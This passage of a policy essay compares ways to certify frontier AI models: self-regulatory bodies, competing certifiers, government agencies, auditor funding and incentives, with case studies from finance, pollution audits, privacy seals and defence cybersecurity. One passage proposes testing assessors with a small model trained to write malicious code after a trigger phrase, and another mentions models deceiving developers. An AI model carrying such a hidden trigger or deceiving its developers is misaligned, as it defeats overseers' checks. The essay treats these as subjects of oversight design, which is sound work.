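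An SRO's most obvious weakness is capture, which happens when a regulator starts to serve the companies it regulates. Critics say this has already happened at FINRA. According to Kahn, Senator Elizabeth Warren has repeatedly accused FINRA of favouring brokerage firms over investors. Brad Bennett, who once ran FINRA's enforcement department, has said that its fines are too low and that some larger firms find it cheaper to pay them occasionally than to comply.

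FINRA gained the power to label high-risk brokerage firms as "restricted" to warn investors, but in the first year it applied the label to none of more than 3,000 firms. SLCG Economic Consulting used public records of complaints, regulatory events and brokers' past employers to identify at least 13 firms that it thought deserved the label. SLCG advises firms in securities lawsuits and may have commercial reasons to find fault, but it is still hard to believe that no firm qualified.

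An AI self-regulatory organization (SRO) might have about a dozen members, each much richer and more influential than a typical broker. If they all opposed an expensive test, the board would hear the same objection from the whole industry. Thomas replies that with so few members, the public and the supervising agency could watch each one closely. He adds that developers already influence policy through lobbying that outsiders rarely see, whereas an SRO would have to propose its rules in public.

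Thomas adds that developers want their rivals to face scrutiny. This may be true when a rule burdens one company more than the others. For instance, a developer with strong security would vote for strict security requirements. But members have no such reason to support a rule that would delay every member's releases by two months.

FINRA's history suggests that governments tend to fix captured regulators only after a scandal. In 1994 researchers noticed that Nasdaq dealers avoided quoting prices in odd eighths of a dollar, which kept their profits on each trade high. The SEC responded by requiring more diverse boards, including seats for the public. FINRA created an office for whistleblowers only after Bernie Madoff's fraud. Thomas notes that the SEC has reviewed the self-regulatory organization model and consistently judged that its advantages outweigh the risk of capture. However, the SEC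 has an interest in reaching that conclusion, since it would have to do FINRA's work if FINRA did not exist.

Graham Steele (2026), in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader…*, argues from the experience of finance that self-regulatory organizations (SROs) can play a narrow role but can't replace public oversight. Nguyen would keep the SRO but widen its membership to include hospitals and banks that use AI, government laboratories and public-interest groups. If the SRO ignored these members' complaints, they could take them to a government overseer.

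### Competing certifiers

Fathom, a group that campaigns for private certification of AI, wants several certifiers instead of one regulator. Its *Independent Oversight Marketplace for AI* proposes that a state government consult the public, set broad safety goals and then license independent verification organisations (IVOs). The IVOs would write technical criteria for meeting those goals and examine companies that volunteer. If the goal were that chatbots must not encourage teenagers to harm themselves, one IVO might test a chatbot with thousands of simulated conversations, while another might also require the company to monitor real ones.

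A company that passes would receive a seal of approval. States could make the seal more attractive by giving its holders some protection from lawsuits. The IVO would withdraw the seal if the company's standards fell, and the state would withdraw the IVO's licence if the IVO lost its independence. States would recognise each other's standards, much as they recognise each other's driving licences.

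Fathom argues that legislators are too slow and know too little to write detailed rules for AI. It expects companies to compete on safety because certification will win them more customers. This might work when buyers can tell a good certificate from a bad one, but SOC 2 reports are a discouraging precedent.

Participation in Fathom's system is voluntary. Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark's *Regulatory Markets* (2023) proposes a compulsory version, in which companies must buy oversight from a private regulator of their choice. The government would license these regulators and set the results they must achieve. The regulators would compete to find the cheapest and most effective methods.

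In both versions, certifiers might compete by being lenient. This danger is greatest for frontier AI because there are so few customers. If six developers were split equally among three certifiers, each certifier would have two clients. Losing one would cost it half its income, so it would have a reason to be lenient even if neither client threatened to leave.

Defenders of these markets reply that a lenient certifier risks losing its licence. Under another proposal, companies would receive a liability shield for joining a certified private governing body, but all of them would lose it if one member's safety lapse led the government to decertify the body. This would give developers a reason to choose a strict body. Thomas objects that this incentive weakens if a body has only a few members.

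A licensing authority would also struggle to carry out its threat to close a certifier. If there were only three, closing one would leave a third of the developers without a certificate, some of them through no fault of their own. The authority would need to give them time to switch, and the remaining certifiers would need enough staff to take them on.

The authority must also be able to tell when an auditor is too lenient. Thomas argues that if government specifies only the required results, it can't tell whether a private auditor's findings are valid without developing and running its own tests, which would mean paying for the same technical work twice. He would have an SRO perform the audits itself, or give outside auditors a fixed process that is easier to check. Some duplication is still justified, though, because repeating a sample of tests may be the only way to catch an auditor who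 finds what the client wants.

Competing certifiers make more sense for the thousands of companies that build products on frontier models. A certifier with 200 such clients can fail one of them without risking much of its revenue. These products also vary so much that a single regulator would struggle to understand them all.

### A government agency

Government could also do the job itself. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, outlined a law along these lines in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), which would let government block risky training. Developers would have to assess their risks, undergo outside testing and accept evaluators inside their companies. They would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

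A government agency does not depend on developers for its income or its board. It can hold classified information about weapons and cyberattacks, and voters can punish the politicians responsible if it fails. But politicians can also interfere with it. According to Thomas, the Supreme Court's decision in *Trump v. Slaughter* now lets the president remove the leaders of independent agencies at will.

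CAISI shows how quickly this can become a problem. The administration replaced its first choice to lead the centre, Colin Burns, because he had worked for Anthropic. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after about three months without giving a reason, while parts of the administration were fighting over AI policy, according to Kahn. An agency in this position would find it hard to fail a model from a company with allies in the White House, or to convince anyone that it had failed another model on the merits.

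Stavros Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, prefers independent standard-setting and auditing to a regulator under White House control. But a self-regulatory organization (SRO) offers only partial protection from politics. In Thomas's blueprint, the president could not dismiss the SRO's board but would control the agency that approves the SRO's rules and budget and can veto new governors.

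Hiring is the other difficulty. Thomas estimates that a good AI engineer costs about $1 million a year and says that Congress does not let civil servants earn that much. He concedes that Congress could in theory exempt an agency from the usual pay scales, fund it through industry fees and let it make rules faster. But he argues that Congress has never given a government regulator all these advantages, while it has repeatedly given them to SROs.

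That is a prediction about Congress, and supporters of an agency can answer that some agencies already manage highly technical work. At the Food and Drug Administration, which approves drugs and medical devices, more than 70 per cent of the staff on auditing teams are technical specialists. An agency could also leave much of the routine work to private assessors and save its best engineers for the most dangerous models.

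The designs differ most in who writes the tests and whether a developer can stay out.

| Design | Who writes the tests | Can a developer stay out? | Government's part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hassabis's standards body | The body's own experts | Yes, at first | Oversees the body and helps with national security tests |
| Thomas's SRO | The SRO's staff | No | Approves the rules and can enforce them itself |
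| Fathom's marketplace | Competing certifiers | Yes | Sets goals and licenses certifiers |
| Hadfield and Clark's regulatory markets | Competing private regulators | No | Sets goals and licenses private regulators |
| Government agency | The agency | No | Does the work or hires others to do it |

### How nine other industries divide the work

Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024), in *Public vs Private Bodies*, studied who audits whom in nine areas, mostly in the United States:

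- the safety of civil aircraft
- radio devices
- cybersecurity at nuclear power plants
- cybersecurity at government contractors
- cybersecurity in the electricity grid
- large online platforms, in the European Union
- the annual reports of public companies
- the risks of financial securities
- medical software

They scored each area on factors such as how much an accident could harm outsiders, how uncertain the risks were, how hard it was to verify a company's claims, and how sensitive the necessary information was. They then compared these scores with how much of the auditing public bodies did themselves.

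Public bodies have done more of the assessment where the risks were more critical and a few companies dominated the market. At nuclear plants, for example, public bodies and the plants' own staff collect the evidence on cybersecurity together, and the public bodies judge it. Radio devices are less dangerous and too numerous for any public body to examine each one, so private parties do most of the assessment.

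From these cases, Stein and colleagues derived a procedure for choosing an auditor:

1. Decide how critical the audit is. If the risks are severe or poorly understood, verification is difficult, or the information is sensitive, the auditor should be a public body or someone it appoints. A company should choose its own auditor only if the risks are well understood and the tests are standardised.
2. Ask who has the necessary staff, skills and access, or could build them efficiently. A large number of audits that need no sensitive information favours private auditors.
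3. Choose the type of auditor that fits both answers.

For AI, this means public bodies would take part directly in tests for critical risks, such as whether a model can help design a biological weapon, when those tests require access to the model's internal workings or to sensitive information. Private auditors could examine a company's governance and most of its security, and run standardised tests that need only ordinary access to the model. A public body would accredit these auditors and penalise them for poor work.

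The study describes what these industries do but does not measure whether their audits prevent accidents. It assumes that arrangements suited to an industry's risks are also effective. Nine cases are too few to separate the effect of risk from that of history or politics. Even without the study, the case for government testing of the most dangerous capabilities is strong, because a private tester would need classified information and might produce instructions for making a weapon.

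The division can be combined with an SRO. Government laboratories could run the most sensitive tests, private assessors could handle the rest, and the SRO could decide whether the combined evidence meets the standard. A developer would then have to influence several organisations to obtain an undeserved certificate. The law would need a rule for disagreements between them, and a sensible one is that the SRO can't certify a model that has failed a government test.

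Stein and colleagues estimate that a public body directly involved in auditing AI would need hundreds of staff in a jurisdiction as large as the United States or the European Union. They scaled staff numbers from the other industries to an American generative AI market worth $25 billion in 2024, and call the result a rough first estimate. The market has since grown much larger, but the number of audits depends more on how many frontier models developers release than on their revenue.

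A different calculation gives a similar answer. The study assumes that testing a model for one threat could take up to a dozen people. If five developers each released three major models a year, and a dozen auditors spent two months testing each model for each of four threats, the 60 tests would require 120 full-time auditors. That excludes the staff needed to examine security and governance, develop new tests and manage the work. At $1 million per auditor, the 120 auditors would cost $120 million a year, less than a tenth of FINRA's budget.

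## Taking industry money without giving industry control

AI developers will probably pay for most of the certification work, whichever institution issues the certificates. When a developer hires its own assessor, an arrangement called auditee-pays, it can influence the findings without bribing or threatening anyone.

### Why assessors go easy on clients

Suppose an assessor concludes that a developer's model should fail. If it says so, the developer will hire somebody else next year, and the assessor will lose future business worth R. If it passes the model anyway, there is a chance q that somebody will find out. The assessor would then lose L in fines, lawsuits and departing clients. A false pass therefore costs qL on average, and honesty pays only if

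qL ≥ R

With R at $10 million, L at $50 million and q at 5 per cent, a false pass costs the assessor $2.5 million on average and saves it $10 million. The chance of discovery would have to exceed 20 per cent for a false pass to lose the assessor money on average.

Harsher penalties help only up to a point, because a small assessor can't lose more than it owns. If L were only $8 million, honesty would not pay even if every false pass were discovered. The model also leaves out professional pride, which keeps many assessors honest even when lying would be profitable.

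Each of the usual remedies changes one of the three terms.

| Remedy | Effect | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Random assignment of assessors | Lowers R, because the client can't drop a strict assessor or rehire a lenient one | The assessor may still want other work from the client |
| Payment from a pooled fund | Lowers R, because the client can't withhold the fee | The client can still shop around if it chooses the assessor |
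| Fixed pay | Lowers R, because a pass earns no bonus | If the fee is too low, the assessor will skip some of the work |
| Rotation after a few years | Lowers R as the assignment nears its end | A reputation for leniency still attracts other clients |
| Back-checks, in which a second team re-examines a sample of the work | Raise q | They deter nobody unless a penalty follows |
| Ban on consulting for the client | Lowers R | The assessment fee itself is still at stake |
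| Ban on later employment with the client | Lowers R for individual staff | Fewer experts will want to become assessors |

If the $10 million consisted of $4 million in future assessments and $6 million in consulting, the consulting ban would reduce the necessary chance of discovery from 20 to 8 per cent. Koivula and Tlaie give the example of Arthur Andersen, which earned millions in consulting fees from the energy company Enron while auditing its accounts, and ignored signs of fraud.

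Individual assessors can have conflicts of interest even if their employer has none. An assessor might hope to work for the developer one day, or might have worked there and still own shares they can't yet sell. The certification body can keep such people away from that developer's cases. It can't exclude everyone who has worked for an AI developer, because too few other people have the necessary skills.

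The value of q depends on what share of assessments a second team repeats and how often it would notice a false pass. If it would notice four out of five, repeating a quarter of the assessments gives a q of 20 per cent. With 15 major models a year, that means repeating about four assessments. If other remedies had already cut R to $2 million, a q of 4 per cent would be enough, which the team could reach by repeating one assessment in 20.

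### An experiment with pollution auditors

In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories likely to cause heavy pollution have to submit an environmental audit every year. The High Court created this system in 1996. It barred audit firms from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row and allowed the regulator to decertify firms for inaccurate reports. But the plants chose and paid their auditors, and hardly anyone checked the results. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit, although proper measurements at a textile plant would have cost about 40,000. Some auditors were evidently making up readings.

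Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement together with the regulator. Their experiment covered 473 plants and lasted two years. About half the plants, chosen at random, kept the old system. For the other half, the researchers made four changes:

- They assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
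- They paid the auditors a fixed 45,000 rupees per audit from a central fund.
- They had engineering colleges repeat 20 per cent of the auditors' readings, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, they paid the most accurate half of the auditors 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 93 per cent of plants met the limit for particulates (fine particles such as soot), mostly with readings just below it. When the engineering colleges measured the same chimneys, they found that 59 per cent of plants were above the limit. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29 per cent of readings as within the limit.

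The new system reduced these false passes by about 80 per cent. Some firms worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not come simply from finding more honest auditors. This also counts against the theory, cited in the study, that auditors who become involved in a client's interests can't psychologically remain impartial.

Pollution was also lower at the plants with the new system, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audits. Most of the improvement came from the dirtiest plants. A few extreme readings at plants under the old system inflated the difference, which shrank to 0.11 standard deviations when the researchers capped the highest 1 per cent of readings.

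The share of readings within the legal limit rose by only 2.7 percentage points, which could be chance. The regulator saved its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit, so plants slightly above it had little reason to clean up, even once the regulator had honest reports about them. An AI certification body could have the same problem if only the most alarming findings had consequences.

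The experiment can't show which of the four changes mattered most, because every plant in the new system received all of them. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus had its own effect, but the researchers did not assign it at random. The two safeguards that already existed on paper clearly weren't enough. The threat of decertification did not deter auditors while q was close to zero, and a three-year limit did not stop them from building a reputation for leniency.

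These results may not fully apply to AI. The researchers raised the money for the central fund themselves, so they did not test whether an industry would keep paying for auditors it can't choose. Gujarat also had dozens of audit firms. If AI had only three qualified assessors, each developer would meet the same ones repeatedly, and an assessor might go easy on a developer in the hope of later work.

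Measuring pollution is also easier than judging a model. Two competent teams should get similar readings from the same chimney, but they may disagree in good faith about whether a model deceived its developer. When they might disagree, a bonus for accuracy would reward assessors for guessing what the second team will say. A certification body could limit the bonus to questions with clear answers, such as whether an inventory of model weights was complete, and have a panel examine disagreements about the rest.

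### Privacy seals and adverse selection

In the early years of online shopping, websites could pay for a seal to reassure customers about their privacy. The best-known seal came from TRUSTe. *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) checked whether sites with the seal deserved more trust than sites without it.

Edelman used data from SiteAdvisor, a company whose software tested websites automatically. It entered a new email address into each site's forms and counted the junk mail that arrived. It also installed the programs that sites offered and scanned them for spyware. Among about half a million popular sites, 50 of the 924 with a TRUSTe seal failed the tests (5.4 per cent), compared with 2.5 per cent of the sites without one. The difference remained when he accounted for the sites' popularity and compared only sites with forms or downloads.

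Edelman's explanation is adverse selection, in which one side of a deal knows something the other can't see, and the people with the most to hide are the most eager to make the deal. A site full of spyware gains much more from a seal than an honest shop with loyal customers does, so if both can get the seal easily, the spyware site is more likely to buy it.

A seal is a good sign only if trustworthy sites are more likely to have it than untrustworthy ones. In Edelman's data, 0.17 per cent of the trustworthy sites had a TRUSTe seal, compared with 0.38 per cent of the untrustworthy ones. A customer who knew these numbers should have trusted a site less after seeing the seal.

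TRUSTe relied mainly on what applicants said about themselves. It had reportedly revoked only two certificates in ten years, and none of the 3,416 complaints it had received since January 2003 had led it to demand a change from a member. It earned a fee only when it certified a site. eWEEK pointed out that TRUSTe, then a non-profit, still got its income from the companies it certified. Non-profit status alone would therefore not protect an AI certification body from the same conflict of interest.

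TRUSTe (2006) disputed the study, saying that 12 per cent of applicants failed to earn certification and that every successful one had to make changes first. The study is also weaker because Edelman sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board and because the software tested for things that TRUSTe's rules did not cover. Those rules allowed a site to send its customers hundreds of emails a week. The narrowness of the rules is not a very reassuring defence, though, since customers probably took the seal to mean that a site was safe.

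A competing seal, BBBOnLine, also charged the sites it certified, but it examined applicants more carefully and required a good record of handling complaints. Only three of its 287 sites failed SiteAdvisor's tests. The sample is too small to be confident that the seal was a good sign, but it did not attract bad sites the way TRUSTe's did. BBBOnLine stayed strict despite taking industry money, but it was much less popular than TRUSTe. It issued only 631 certificates and later closed to new applicants.

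A voluntary certificate for AI could also attract the wrong applicants, because the developers with the worst reputations would gain the most from it. The certification body can reduce this problem by charging the same fee whether a developer passes or is refused, and by publishing refusals so that a developer can't quietly apply to another certifier. Edelman also proposes letting people sue certifiers for their worst mistakes, which would make those mistakes more expensive for the certifier.

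### Credit ratings before 2008

A credit rating is a published opinion on how likely a borrower is to repay a debt. Investors originally paid for ratings by subscription. In 1970 the rating agencies began charging the companies whose bonds they rated. Demos gives two reasons for the switch. Photocopiers had made it easy for investors to get ratings without paying, and regulators had come to rely on ratings so heavily that bond issuers needed them.

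Like a publication that readers can photocopy, an AI certificate is hard to sell to the people who use it. It protects the public only if everyone can see the result, and nobody needs to pay for a result they can see for free. That leaves developers or taxpayers to pay for it.

The two largest credit rating agencies, Moody's and Standard & Poor's, each rated more than 10,000 securities backed by home loans in 2006 and 2007, and gave many of them the highest rating, AAA. From July 2007 they downgraded the vast majority of those AAA ratings to junk, according to the US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations in *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis*. The downgrades helped cause the financial crisis.

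Senate investigators found that analysts at both agencies had known about the growing risks in the mortgage market. *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis* notes that accurate ratings were not in the agencies' short-term interest, because such ratings would have discouraged investors, slowed the creation of new securities and so reduced the agencies' profits. An agency that rated strictly risked losing the client as well as shrinking the whole market it depended on.

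Issuers had been paying for ratings for more than 35 years by then, so the payment system can't be the only cause. But the pressure seems to grow with the money at stake. Duflo and colleagues cite a study that compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by issuers and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the issuer-paid agency had more business to lose.

Reform since then has mostly left the conflict in place. In 2008 New York's attorney general got the agencies to agree to charge for ratings upfront, so that an issuer could not withhold the fee after seeing a bad rating, but the issuer could still choose a different agency next time. The Dodd-Frank financial reform law of 2010 did little to change who pays, according to Banker & Tradesman. The Senate investigators suggested that the SEC rank the agencies by the accuracy of their ratings. Such a ranking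 is easier for bonds than for AI, because some borrowers fail to repay every year. AI assessors may work for a decade without a catastrophe that proves any of them wrong, so ranking them by accuracy would have to rely on back-checks.

### Ways to pay for AI assessments

The simplest option is for each developer to hire an assessor directly. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* reports that OpenAI's policy blueprint would let developers hire their own auditors, while a bipartisan draft bill in Congress would have CAISI license auditors. Fathom considers OpenAI's version the weakest of the proposals it compares. Licensing raises L, because an assessor could lose its licence, but it does not lower R if the developer can still choose among the licensed assessors.

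Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) acknowledges that developers might go "evaluator shopping" for whoever demands the least. It suggests that government agencies rate evaluators on criteria such as the rigour of their public reasoning, and that the most important cases be assigned at random among highly rated evaluators. It lists pooled funding and waiting periods before an evaluator's staff may take other jobs only as options, but it does require evaluators to certify their independence. Signing a certificate is easy, and the Gujarat experiment gives more reason to trust random assignment and back-checks.

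An independent non-profit organisation would run Koivula and Tlaie's pooled fund, choose the assessors and rotate them after a set period. Each developer would contribute 0.05 per cent of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. Koivula and Tlaie expected in 2025 that this would raise $10 million to $50 million from each large company.

Koivula and Tlaie propose that the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own association, bring the fund's founding members together and provide the first money. This is a weakness because the Forum's members could then influence who writes the fund's rules. If contributions are voluntary, they could also threaten to leave, and in a fund with five equal contributors, each departure would remove a fifth of the budget.

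Capital spending is also a poor measure of what a developer should pay. *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that Amazon expects to spend $220 billion on capital investment in 2026. If all of that counted as AI, Amazon would owe the fund $110 million. Anthropic, which trains some of the most capable models, would owe little because it rents most of its computers. It spent $5.6 billion on computing in the second quarter of 2026, according to its filing for a stock market listing, as reported in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026).

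Thomas would therefore charge the companies that supply computing power and let them pass the cost on to their customers. The law would set a minimum and a maximum rate, as a percentage of computing spending, and the supervising agency would approve the budget. A developer could not withhold its share without giving up the computing power it buys. Because every customer would pay a little, including users of foreign models on American machines, no single developer would provide much of the money.

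This levy is the best of the industry-funded options, but the companies paying it would not be neutral. Amazon, Google and Microsoft, Anthropic's main suppliers of computing power, have all invested in the company and also sell their own AI products. Even if they could not refuse to pay, they could lobby for the lowest rate the law allows. The law would also have to count the computing power that companies supply to themselves, or a developer with its own data centres would pay nothing.

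Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, want neutral money, not industry money, to pay for the standard that defines "safe" and "tested". Developers would pay for testing tools that every assessor could use, and public-interest organisations would carry out the tests. The developers would commit their money for several years in the same agreement that gives assessors access to their models, so that they could not quietly withdraw the money or the access.

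The incentive model supports treating the standard separately from the assessments. A back-check can reveal that an assessor misapplied the standard, but it can't reveal that the standard was too weak, because the second team uses the same one. If developers persuaded the people writing the standard to leave out a dangerous capability, the certificate would mislead people even if every assessor were honest.

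Neutral funding is hard to find. Koivula and Tlaie describe philanthropic support for assessors as unpredictable and insufficient, and donors may own shares in AI companies. Legislators can cut a government budget whenever they dislike a result. But writing a standard costs much less than testing models. If the writing took 30 specialists at $1 million each per year, a donor or legislature could guarantee five years of work with $150 million.

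Shared tools deserve some of the same suspicion. If developers paid for excellent tests of hacking skill and poor tests of deception, assessors would struggle to enforce a requirement about deception, even if the neutral experts had written it well. The people who write the standard should decide which tools the industry's money buys.

### What it would cost

This rough budget uses Thomas's estimate that a good AI engineer costs about $1 million a year. The other figures are assumptions for a body that examines 15 major models a year.

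| Item | Yearly cost |
|---|---|
| 300 technical specialists at $1 million each | $300 million |
| 200 lawyers, investigators and other staff at $250,000 each | $50 million |
| Computing for tests, at $5 million per model | $75 million |
| Outside teams for back-checks | $25 million |
| Secure buildings, equipment and savings | $50 million |
| Total | $500 million |

Quiroz-Gutierrez puts the 2026 capital spending of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and SpaceX, which owns xAI, at up to $828 billion. The body would cost 0.06 per cent of that, about what the five companies spend in five hours. Some of this spending is unrelated to frontier AI, so the body's cost would be a larger share of frontier AI spending alone.

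The cost of certification can also be compared with developers' computing bills alone. At its second-quarter rate, Anthropic would spend $22.4 billion a year on computing. If five developers each spent that much and split the cost of certification equally, each would pay $100 million, or about 0.45 per cent of its computing bill. Even if the test computing cost five times as much as assumed, each developer's share would be less than 1 per cent of that bill.

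### Depending on the industry's growth

A levy on computing stops any one developer from threatening the certification body's budget, but the body would still earn more when the whole industry grows. If it refused certificates to several models and developers responded by buying fewer chips, its income would fall. Credit rating agencies were in a similar position before 2008, because strict ratings would have slowed the market their fees came from.

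Spending on AI can also change quickly for reasons unrelated to safety. Chang (2026) reports in *AI spending surge puts tech giants’ cash flow under scrutiny* that Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Meta will spend nearly three times as much in 2026 as two years earlier. Four of the five companies in Quiroz-Gutierrez's total spent more cash than they generated in the third quarter, and investors have begun to worry.

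Income from a levy on capital spending would rise and fall with that spending. Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* puts spending by the largest data-centre companies at $154 billion in 2023, slightly less than the year before, $241 billion in 2024 and $777 billion in 2026. A levy of 0.06 per cent would have raised $92 million in 2023 and would raise $466 million in 2026. If spending then fell back to its 2024 level, the levy would raise $145 million, less than half of what the 300 specialists cost. The certification body would have to dismiss staff just as developers short of money might be tempted to cut corners on safety.

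Thomas's minimum rate does not prevent this, because the same percentage raises less money when spending falls. It would be safer to set the budget in dollars, based on how many developers and models the body has to examine, and adjust the rate each year to raise that amount. Raising $500 million would require a levy of only 0.21 per cent, even at the 2024 level of spending. Savings equal to a year's costs would give legislators time to respond to a sudden fall in revenue. A budget based on workload might lead the body to demand unnecessary retests to justify an increase, so the supervising agency should check the workload before approving one.

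A fixed budget does not completely remove the objection. If developers stopped training frontier models, the body would have nothing to examine and its staff would lose their jobs. The staff could still judge one model or one developer fairly, but they would have a personal interest in whether frontier training continues at all, so a government should make that decision.

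## Approving and supervising the assessors

An assessor with no financial reason to please a developer can still do poor work, for instance because nobody on its staff knows how to test a model. Somebody has to decide which organisations may act as assessors and keep checking their work after approving them. In cybersecurity, accounting and medical devices, approved assessors have missed problems they were there to find.

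### The accreditation chain

A certification body audits a company before issuing it an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate for the way it manages AI. Ideally, an accreditation body has also examined the certification body. In Britain, the United Kingdom Accreditation Service (UKAS) does this. Accreditation bodies in different countries examine one another so that a German buyer, for example, can rely on a British certificate.

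Accreditors work from international standards. Under ISO/IEC 17021-1, the standard for certifiers of management systems, the auditors who examined a company may not decide whether it gets the certificate. Certifiers also may not help companies set up their management systems as consultants. A certifier that carried out a company's internal audits must wait at least two years before certifying the system it audited.

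The accreditor checks such things by reading the certifier's files, interviewing its staff and sending someone to watch an audit. It does not repeat the audit, and auditors are probably more careful than usual when they know someone is watching.

ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, adds requirements for bodies that certify AI management systems, including what their auditors need to know about AI and how long an audit should take. Without such rules, a certifier could send auditors who had only examined office networks. Those auditors could confirm that a developer had a procedure for testing models, but they could not judge whether the tests were sound.

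ISO/IEC 42006 covers the auditing of management systems, so an auditor who meets it may still be unable to tell whether a model can help build a weapon. Accreditors of testing laboratories have a better way to check technical skill. They send several laboratories the same sample and compare the results. An AI accreditor could train a small model with a hidden ability, such as writing malicious code after a particular phrase, and give it to every applicant. Assessors who failed to find the ability would not be ready to examine a frontier model.

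Accreditation is often optional. According to the UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025), several certifications were offered as evidence of competence in AI assurance, but none came from a UKAS-accredited organisation, and their quality was hard to judge.

### Defence contractors and the shortage of assessors

The US Department of Defense, now also called the Department of War, relies on about 200,000 private companies. Since 2016 it has required those that handle sensitive unclassified information, such as drawings of a weapon part, to meet 110 security requirements. At first, companies mostly declared their own compliance. In 2019 the department's inspector general found that companies were not consistently meeting the requirements, according to *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal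 programmes for Congress.

The department responded in 2020 with the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), a programme to verify compliance, and simplified it in 2024. The Cyber AB, a non-profit under contract with the department, is the programme's only accreditor. It approves the private assessment firms that defence contractors hire and pay. Government assessors examine each assessment firm's own network security, and ISACA, a professional association, certifies the individual assessors.

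The Cyber AB (2026) explained in a letter to the department why self-assessment fails, based on its own experience. Its staff assessed the organisation's network before outsiders did, and were less rigorous than the outsiders. IT staff who report a weakness to their managers may seem to be admitting that they did their jobs badly. The Cyber AB has an obvious interest in outside assessment, but its account is believable and could apply to a safety team inside an AI company.

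The department planned to introduce the requirements over several years.

| Phase | Planned date | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | November 2025 | Companies assess themselves |
| 2 | November 2026 | Private firms assess companies that handle sensitive information |
| 3 | November 2027 | Government staff assess companies with the most sensitive information |
| 4 | November 2028 | All contractors and subcontractors must comply fully |

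The department suspended Phase 2 on 13 July 2026, before it could begin, and ordered a 60-day review. The Department of War's *Forging the Arsenal of Freedom* (2026) attributes the suspension to "prohibitive compliance costs and bureaucratic burdens" that were driving innovative companies out of defence work. Officials also cited a shortage of approved assessors, according to SecurityWeek. A second memo told contracting officers to remove the outside assessments from new solicitations and existing contracts, as the law blog Byte Back (2026) reports.

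CMMC had a severe shortage of assessors. About 80,000 companies were expected to need an outside assessment, according to *Pentagon Suspends CMMC Phase II Requirements for Defense Contractors* (Poireault, 2026). By August 2026, roughly 2,000 of them, or 2.5 per cent, had a certificate. The Cyber AB counted just over 110 assessment firms and 1,100 certified assessors. Experts quoted in *Pentagon Needs More CMMC Third-Party Assessors to Increase Compliance Rates* (Host, 2026) wanted thousands of assessors instead of about 100, though the 100 probably refers to firms.

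A certificate lasts three years, so 80,000 companies would need about 26,700 assessments a year. If the existing 1,100 assessors worked in pairs, each pair would have to complete nearly one assessment a week. If each assessment took a pair three weeks, including preparation and the report, the programme would need about 3,500 assessors. The Cyber AB expected to have enough by the end of 2028, two years after Phase 2 was supposed to start.

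In March 2026, four months before the suspension, GAO warned that the department had not worked out what to do if there were too few private assessors. Officials said they could issue waivers. GAO replied that waivers would not fix the shortage, and that too many could defeat the programme's purpose.

Contractors weren't ready either. In a survey published in October 2025, only 1 per cent felt fully prepared for an outside audit. The department now relies on self-assessment again, along with some government assessments. Poireault (2026) reports in *US Defense Contractors Admit Their CMMC Scores May Not Be Accurate* that contractors' scores have reached a record high, but that many contractors doubt their own scores are accurate.

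In October the review's task force outlined short- and medium-term steps to address the programme's problems (Federal News Network, *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC*, 2026). In December a Florida assessment firm sued the Pentagon, arguing that it had bypassed public rulemaking when it paused the assessments (DiMolfetta, Wilkers and colleagues, *Cyber auditor sues Pentagon over pause on CMMC audit requirements*, 2026). Firms had trained staff and secured their networks because the government promised them customers. The Cyber AB, whose programme had already gone through a three-year rulemaking pause, warned that its assessors would probably not survive another long one.

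Frontier AI needs far fewer assessors than cybersecurity does, since only a handful of developers would need examining. But the necessary skills are rarer, and the developers are hiring the same people. It would be safer for a law to set a fixed date for compulsory assessment, and let government staff do the work if there are still too few private assessors by then. Delaying the requirement until enough assessors have been accredited would give developers who dislike assessment a reason to hire the assessors' best staff.

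### Cloud services and the agency's signature

A company that wants to sell cloud services to US government agencies usually needs approval through the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP). The company hires and pays an accredited assessor, which tests its security controls, tries to break in, and writes a report. An agency official reads the report and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Other agencies can then reuse the evidence.

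This division of labour gives the final decision to an official the vendor does not pay. The official also has a reason to be careful, because the agency's own data will be at risk. But the official knows only what the assessor found and chose to write down, and an agency that already depends on the service will find it hard to refuse approval.

In 2023 hackers linked to China read the emails of senior officials at the State and Commerce Departments. The emails were stored in Microsoft's cloud, which had FedRAMP approval. The hackers had obtained a digital signing key that Microsoft created in 2016 and should have retired years earlier. The key let them forge the credentials that open other people's mailboxes.

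A federal review board concluded that Microsoft could have prevented the intrusion. It recommended that FedRAMP periodically re-examine old approvals and hold special reviews after serious incidents. In 2019, 15 of 24 agencies told congressional auditors that they did not always use FedRAMP when approving cloud services.

An AI certification body could copy the separation between assessor and decision-maker, but it would need technical staff who can question an assessor's report. Those staff should have the power to make the assessor run more tests at the developer's expense.

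### Inspecting the auditors of public companies

Auditors of American public companies face much closer supervision. After the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) in 2002. The PCAOB is a private non-profit, but the SEC appoints its board and approves its rules and budget. Most of its money comes from a levy on public companies and brokers, so an audit firm can't cut its budget after a bad inspection.

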